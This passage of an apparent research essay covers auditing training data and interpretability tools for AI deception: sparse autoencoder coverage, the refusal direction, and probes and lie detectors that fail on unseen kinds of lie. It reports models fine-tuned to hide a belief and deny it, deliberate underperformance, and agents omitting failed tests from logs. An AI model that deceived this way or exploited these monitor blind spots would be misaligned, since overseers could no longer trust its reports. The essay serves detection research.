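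If the sample contains no relevant documents, the limit on the total number of misses also applies to each kind, so the four certificates together have a 5 percent chance of error. A sample of 890,000 would rarely contain no relevant documents. An auditor who wants a separate limit for each kind, regardless of what the sample contains of the others, has to divide the 5 percent among the four. At 1.25 percent each, the limit for lying by omission requires about 1.3 million labels.

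Narrowing the collection greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If the auditor cares about lying by omission only in agent logs, and these logs make up 500,000 of the excluded documents, about 45,000 clean labels are enough at the original 5 percent.

If the search found no documents of some kind, certified recall for that kind is zero no matter how many clean labels the auditor collects, unless the auditor labels almost everything. The sample can still show how large such a kind might be. If the search missed a kind with 300 documents, a random sample of 99,000 excluded documents would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. This holds even for a kind nobody has thought of, if the labellers recognise the document as relevant.

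### Counting features without a list

An auditor can draw an elusion sample because they have a list of the excluded documents. No such list exists of everything a model represents, so nobody can randomly sample the features that an autoencoder failed to learn. Researchers have instead taken lists of concepts from outside the model and checked how many have a feature in the autoencoder.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which is also the source of the figure for London boroughs. They gave the model a phrase that named a concept, took the five features that responded most strongly to its last token, and had Claude describe each one. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. The researchers also compared the results with word frequencies for 100 to 200 each of chemical elements,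 cities, animals and foods.

Common concepts nearly always had a feature, while rare ones often had none. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of features in use. The largest autoencoder used only about 12 million of its 34 million features, so its threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

Suppose each document in the rare-risk version is 1,000 tokens long and each of the 1,290 relevant ones mentions the risk once. The risk then appears about once in 7.8 million tokens, so an autoencoder of that size would probably have a feature for it. A kind of case that accounted for a tenth of the relevant documents would appear about once in 78 million tokens and probably wouldn't have one. These estimates are rough because Templeton and colleagues measured concepts that, unlike lying by omission, a single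 word can name.

A concept may be present in the activations even if it has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that a feature may appear differently across contexts, so finding it in one set of documents doesn't show how it behaves in another.

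### How the training text changes what an autoencoder finds

Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept needed to be common in the model's training text or in the autoencoder's, because the two were very similar. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, kept the model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's training text. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of text. One was trained on the Pile, a large general collection they describe as web text, and the other on chatbot conversations.

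Kissane and colleagues then looked for the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had identified. To compute it, they subtracted the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. One feature from the chat autoencoder matched this direction better than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder combined. The chat feature activated mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The closest Pile feature activated on words like "bomb" and seemed to represent harm in general. They suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions.

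On the usual quality checks, each autoencoder accounted for about 81 percent of the variation in activations on its own type of text, and the Pile autoencoder still accounted for 75 percent on chat text. An auditor who looked only at those figures could easily have missed the loss of a concept that matters for safety. The experiment covered one small model and one autoencoder per dataset, but Kissane and colleagues cite similar results from other work. In one case, adding synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix gave an autoencoder more features on that subject.

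Muhamed and colleagues measured what their specialised autoencoders gained from retrieved text. For each feature, they listed the ten tokens whose likelihood it raised most in the model's output, and counted how many tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The autoencoder trained on text from embedding search covered many more rare tokens than one trained further on general web text. Tokens are only a stand-in for concepts, though many of the newly covered ones were physics terms.

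They also tried to make the autoencoder pay more attention to rare material within the retrieved text. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a few badly reconstructed examples hardly matter. The tilted objective replaces the average over *N* examples with

(1/*t*) × log[(e^(*tL₁*) + e^(*tL₂*) + … + e^(*tL_N*)) / *N*]

where *L* is the loss on each example and *t* sets the tilt. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2. The tilted loss is about 3.7 when *t* is 1, and approaches 5 as *t* grows, so training concentrates on the worst case.

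Tilting further increased the coverage of rare tokens. It also made the features easier to describe, in that another model could better predict from a written description which new passages would activate a feature. Specialised training without tilting had not made them easier to describe. But tilted features tend to be broader, so they are less useful for making precise changes to the model's behaviour. Tilting also only gives more weight to rare examples that are in the corpus, so it doesn't help with kinds of cases that the search missed.

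The best-known result from the paper concerns a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed features that carried gender and measured accuracy on the worst-served of four groups, male and female professors and nurses:

| Autoencoder | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
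|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | |
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, starting from the cut version | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 12.5 points falls to half a point once both classifiers are retrained. The gain remains large only where the researchers had removed most of the general autoencoder's features. Targeted text therefore seems most valuable when the general autoencoder lacks the relevant features, which is likely for rare risks. But the researchers knew that gender was the problem and used labelled examples to choose which features to remove. An auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception has neither that knowledge nor labelled examples.

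### Features that a safety dataset never activates

Researchers have recently begun to use autoencoders to look for gaps in datasets. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the developers of the Qwen models, describes a test on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts for safety training. A judge model read descriptions of the features in an autoencoder with about 65,000 features and picked out those relevant to safety. The developers then measured

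coverage = target features that at least one document activates / all target features

Adding more documents from the collection or generating safety prompts without a specific target raised coverage slowly and left substantial gaps. Coverage reached 99.74 percent with the same number of prompts when the developers generated them from descriptions of particular features and kept only those that activated the intended feature.

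That figure is a share of the autoencoder's features that the judge considers relevant. Suppose a model has 100 concepts related to deception, the autoencoder has features for 60 of them, and the corpus activates 57 of those features. Coverage is 57 out of 60, or 95 percent, but the auditor has reached only 57 percent of the concepts. A feature also counts as fully covered after one passing activation, even if the corpus holds too little text to study it.

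*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a dataset with a larger "anchor" corpus, lists the relevant features that only the anchor activates, and generates examples for them. Its measure of coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on later tasks, so the missing features seem to matter. But the measure leaves out any concept absent from both the dataset and the anchor.

### Using features to search for missed documents

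An auditor can turn this method into a search:

1. Choose the features that respond more strongly to the corpus than to ordinary text.
2. Run the model and the autoencoder on the excluded documents.
3. Rank the documents by how strongly they activate the chosen features.
4. Read those at the top and add the relevant ones to the corpus.

Searching by feature activations could find documents that other methods miss, because it compares documents by how the audited model represents them. For example, a log in which an agent leaves out a failed test may activate the same feature as an obvious lie, even though the two share no words.

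The search can also be circular, because the auditor uses the corpus to choose features and then uses those features to find more documents. If the corpus has no cases of lying by omission, the auditor will not choose a feature in step 1 that responds only to such cases. If the search then finds nothing new, the corpus looks complete even though those cases are missing. The problem is worse if the auditor also trained the autoencoder on the corpus.

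Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied refusal in a small Llama model. Of 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. A linear formula based on those 75 predicted whether the model would refuse with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. The formula's simplicity may partly explain the poor result, but the selected features evidently left out much of what determines whether the model refuses.

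Some of the features also had several meanings. One responded to requests for conspiracy stories among the harmful prompts and to requests for email subject lines among the harmless ones, so a search using that feature would return a lot of office correspondence.

The auditor can reduce the circularity by starting from the whole collection rather than the corpus. The auditor lists the autoencoder features that at least one excluded document activates and no corpus document does. A model or an expert picks out the features whose descriptions sound relevant, and the auditor reads the documents that activate them most strongly. This could reveal a kind of case that looks nothing like the seeds, but only if the autoencoder has a feature for it and the feature's description is accurate. It also requires running the model on all 9,900,000 excluded documents.

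### Probes on kinds of lie they have not seen

A probe doesn't depend on an autoencoder's features, but it can fail on kinds of lie that its labelled examples lack.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts that a model read under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). They found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and their corrected figure was 73.2 percent. They also cite Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of several kinds of lie, on which such probes performed near chance in many settings.

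*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested the same design on another model. On MASK questions where pressure led the model to contradict facts it could otherwise state correctly, the probe scored 0.374, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the ten test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them.

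Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that the information can be present even when a probe fails to find it. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other kinds:

| Test | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the tested kind |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a false account of insider trading | 0.874 | 0.950 |
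| Reporting an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Deliberately performing badly | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Both probes could use the same 100 main directions of variation in the role-play activations. Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples of the new kind to pick about 14 of those directions, then trained only on role-play, which raised the last score to 0.832. When a language model picked the directions from descriptions alone, the score rose to only 0.662. So the role-play text contained nearly enough information, but the researchers needed examples of the new kind to know which part of it to use.

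A low score is poor evidence that a model doesn't represent a kind of deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly argues that a probe scoring below chance doesn't by itself show that the model no longer represents what is true. It recommends training probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist.

Adding the missing kinds of text to a probe's training data usually fixes its failures on those kinds. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes each trained on one of five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one.

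It is less clear that variety helps with kinds that are still missing. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models, rather than probes, to answer whether they had just lied. The detectors scored 0.95 on kinds of lie from their training data and between 0.70 and 0.75 on the rest. Mixing in more datasets didn't close the gap. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on one sort of false claim of inability also caught deliberate mistakes at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. Bad labels may explain some of the gap, since a second check changed about a quarter of the labels.

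A corpus with lies about a hundred subjects could still contain only one kind of lie, and the variety of subjects does little to make up for that. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

### When the model learned to lie in training

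Even a corpus with every kind of lie may not be enough, because a model can represent the same behaviour differently depending on how it acquired it. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One group, for example, believed that the user was female, said so in their private reasoning, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers compared how well detectors worked on these models and on models that a prompt had told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5:

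| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The first probe's ranking score fell less than its accuracy did, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its failure came from a badly placed threshold. The third result matters most for a targeted corpus. When a prompt told a model to keep the same secret about gender, that probe still scored 0.85. Its decline on the trained models therefore probably comes from the fine-tuning rather than the kind of lie, and better coverage of the kinds of lie wouldn't fix that. A model that read the trained models' private reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected those models for stating their beliefs there.

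Later training can also change how a model represents what it learned from documents. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes transferred much better between sycophantic lies and other kinds of lies in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat models made from them. The further training changed how the models represented sycophancy, even though the documents used to train the base models stayed the same.

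### Concepts that no document states

A model can also learn something that isn't stated in any document in the collection. It can pick up a habit from training rewards, as did the model that learned to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more critically. A search of its training text might find no documents that recommend this. Models can also infer things from related material, as the protein models did when they learned about viruses from non-viral sequences.

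Models can also combine what they know. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for code that adds numbers. It responded to a function that did no addition itself but called another function that did. Similarly, a model might learn from some documents that supervisors reward finished work and from others how to write a test report, and combine the two to write a false one. Neither set of documents would count as relevant to deception.

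Individual training examples can have effects that aren't apparent from their text. Habibi and colleagues estimated how each of 200 examples of refusing or helping would change the link between particular features and refusal. Many had their largest effect on features they weren't meant to influence, and leaving such examples out of training raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. An auditor who selects documents by their content would have no reason to pick these out.

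To find such concepts, an auditor has to test the model as well as search its documents. Cooney and colleagues gave their gender-secret models tasks unlike those in training, such as translating sentences into languages whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief in 78 percent of cases. The researchers knew which belief to test for because they had put it in the models.
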